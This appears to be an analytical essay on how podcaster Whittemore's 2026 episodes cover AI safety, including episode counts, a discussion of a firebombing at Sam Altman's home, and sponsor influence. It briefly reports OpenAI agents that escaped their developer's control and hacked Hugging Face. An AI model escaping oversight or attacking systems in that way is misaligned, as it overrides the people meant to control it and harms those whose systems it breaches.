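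In the descriptions from 13 to 31 August, Whittemore wrote about a "backlash" and never used "doomer" or "accelerationist". "Backlash" is less insulting than "doomer", but it covers people with very different complaints, from electricity bills to mistrust of large technology companies. A listener who hears that the backlash is getting "stupider" might dismiss a serious objection along with a silly advertisement.

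### The episode on violence

In spring 2026 Whittemore covered claims that people who campaign about AI risk had incited violence. The claims were probably about an attack that April, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco.

Whittemore read at length from a post by Jordan Schachtel, an independent journalist who blamed "AI doomers". Speaking for himself, Whittemore said that many prominent people had condemned the violence.

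One version of the accusation deserves an answer. If campaigners keep telling the public that a handful of executives are about to get everyone killed, an unstable person may decide that attacking one of them is self-defense. Critics often cite a 2023 *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares's co-author, argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was writing about states enforcing an international agreement, not individuals taking revenge, but a frightened reader could miss the difference.

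However, the same accusation would apply to almost any serious warning. People have committed violence over abortion, animal testing and climate change, and we don't usually conclude that everyone who argued about those subjects incited it. Campaigners also have a practical reason to oppose violence, since hurting one executive would not stop a company from training models and would damage public support for the laws and treaties they want. And how badly one listener reacts to a warning about AI doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

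Whittemore's reply deals with only part of this. Condemning an attack shows that campaigners did not approve of it, but Schachtel's complaint was that they had helped cause it. To judge that, a listener would need to know what the attacker had read, what he believed, and whether anyone had encouraged him to act. Whittemore was fair to Schachtel in letting him make his case in his own words, but less fair to the people Schachtel accused. He followed a long accusation with only a general statement that many people condemned the violence, which makes the accusation easier to remember than the answer.

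### Counting the episodes

Whittemore released 16 episodes from 13 to 31 August 2026. In the strict count below, an episode is mainly about safety or regulation if the main part of its description concerns AI systems escaping control, their misuse or security, or rules for the companies that build them. Jobs, prices, poor-quality output and the local effects of data centers don't qualify. Episodes with a qualifying topic only in the list of headlines go in the second row.

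| Where safety or regulation appears | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | 2 | 3 |
| Headlines only | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 8 |

The two main episodes are the one on the backlash and "How We Deal With Rogue AI" (27 August), about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The backlash episode is a borderline case, since part of it concerned data centers. The four episodes in the second row had these headlines:

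- changes to the White House's framework for testing models (13 August)
- OpenAI's introduction of "private safety processing" (20 August)
- the stalled self-regulatory body (28 August)
- restrictions on AI chips, and a victory for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon (31 August)

The loose count adds a 21 August explainer on data centers and a 17 August headline about Anthropic keeping a powerful new model internal. The description gives no reason for keeping it internal.

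The 16 episodes ran for about seven hours and 55 minutes in total. The two main ones ran for 58 minutes, or 12%, including advertisements and some unrelated headlines. Ten of the 16 were mostly about which AI products to use or how to use them. Their topics included a ranking of models, nine techniques to try and five rules for writing with AI.

The sample is small and leaves out the first 12 days of August, when Whittemore released "The Right Way to Worry About AI", so a count of the whole month would include at least one more safety episode. The share also depends heavily on the news. Of the five episodes Whittemore released from 24 to 29 July, two were mainly about safety or regulation, and another covered new questions about the Hugging Face attack in its headlines. A month without an escape or an open letter might have no safety episodes.

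### What kind of problem is it?

None of the 16 descriptions mentions extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The description of the rogue-agent episode comes closest, referring to "theoretical risks" becoming real. Elsewhere in August, safety usually appeared as a policy question.

Safety also came up as a security issue on 2 September, when Whittemore included the news that OpenAI's Astra model had crossed a critical cybersecurity threshold. The main segment that day was about whether Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was worth its cost and where it belonged in a listener's "personal model stack". Both topics are reasonable to cover, but a listener could easily treat the warning about Astra as one more product feature to compare.

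Danger can also mean trouble with a supplier. On 31 August Whittemore discussed why OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor, which makes a coding tool, mattered to other businesses. He argued that they should avoid depending on any single provider by planning for open-weight models, sending different tasks to different models, and controlling the software that connects those models to their work. This is sensible advice for a company, but it does nothing about the larger danger, since a business that uses five models is no better protected than a business that uses one if a lab loses control of its model.

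The argument over open-weight models shows how much framing matters. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. This is a great advantage for businesses because nobody can cut off their access, but many safety researchers see it as the main problem because users can remove the safeguards with further training. Supporters reply that outsiders can inspect an open model and that leaving the best AI to a few companies is also dangerous.

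In "Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI—and Against Anthropic" (28 July), Whittemore promised to explain why the coalition had formed, "what each side stands to gain" and how the fight could affect US policy. Free models bring business to companies that sell chips and computing power, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on free ones. But these interests don't tell us whether releasing a particular model is safe, which depends on what the model can do, how easily people can remove its safeguards and whether defenders gain as much from it as attackers. Whittemore may have covered these questions in the recording, but his episode description presents the dispute as a contest between companies.

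By October, regulation was one of several topics. *The 5 Debates Shaping AI*, released on 11 October 2026, reused the format of Whittemore's most popular episode. In it, he asked whether revenue can justify spending on infrastructure, whether AI is a mass market, whether businesses want control or just cheaper models, who should regulate AI, and whether data centers can win over their neighbors.

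According to the chapter times in the Snipd app, the segment on self-regulation and government oversight lasted just under three minutes of a 25-minute episode. It was the shortest of the five debates, while the segment on revenue and infrastructure lasted about six and a half minutes. Asking who should regulate AI assumes that somebody should, which many accelerationists would dispute. But none of the debates asked whether the AI companies should slow down, although more than a thousand of their employees had asked for the means to do so ten weeks earlier.

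### Does the money matter?

A reader could object that Whittemore has a financial reason to play down danger. AI and consulting companies sponsor the show, and he sells AI training and planning himself. One August sponsor, Harbor, invited listeners to invest in "the AI ecosystem".

Whittemore does cover bad news about AI, contrary to the simplest form of this objection. Besides the two safety episodes, he released one in late August on the industry's unkept promises, one on problems such as low-quality AI output and the loss of human skills, and one on opposition to data centers. These five episodes took up about a third of the running time. The data center episode was the longest of the 16, at 36 minutes, although he also used it to show where "the loudest claims fall apart".

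The rogue-agent episode is even better evidence that Whittemore doesn't avoid subjects to protect his advertisers. One of its sponsors, Hyperagent, advertised "a fleet of always-on agents", yet he spent the main segment on agents that had escaped their developer's control.

A subtler form of the objection, that the show favors criticism that doesn't threaten its sponsors, is harder to dismiss. Most of the criticism he covers concerns problems a company can work on while still buying AI, by training its staff, checking the output or signing up a second supplier. Some sponsors even benefit from this kind of worry. In July, for instance, Retool was offering to secure apps that people had built with AI. A halt by the labs would cost his sponsors money, and the people who call for one get less time, as they did in the July episode on the employees' letter. The 16 August descriptions name no safety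 campaigner, and the most prominent critic in them is Amodei, who runs an AI company.

Still, a host with no sponsors might make similar choices. People who listen to a show about using AI at work want to hear about tools, and Whittemore was a technology entrepreneur before any of these companies paid him. To help distinguish the influence of money from his own convictions, a researcher could compare his 2023 episodes with recent ones to see whether he became less worried as his consulting business grew. They could also compare his coverage of the same events with that of a similar show that takes no money from AI companies.

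It is also unclear what safety researchers or accelerationists think of his coverage. Snipd lists 630 clips for the October debates, which is a sign that they were popular but not that he is right about risk.

The money probably affects Whittemore's choice of subjects more than what he says about safety. That still matters because, most weeks, his choice of subjects determines whether listeners hear about safety at all.
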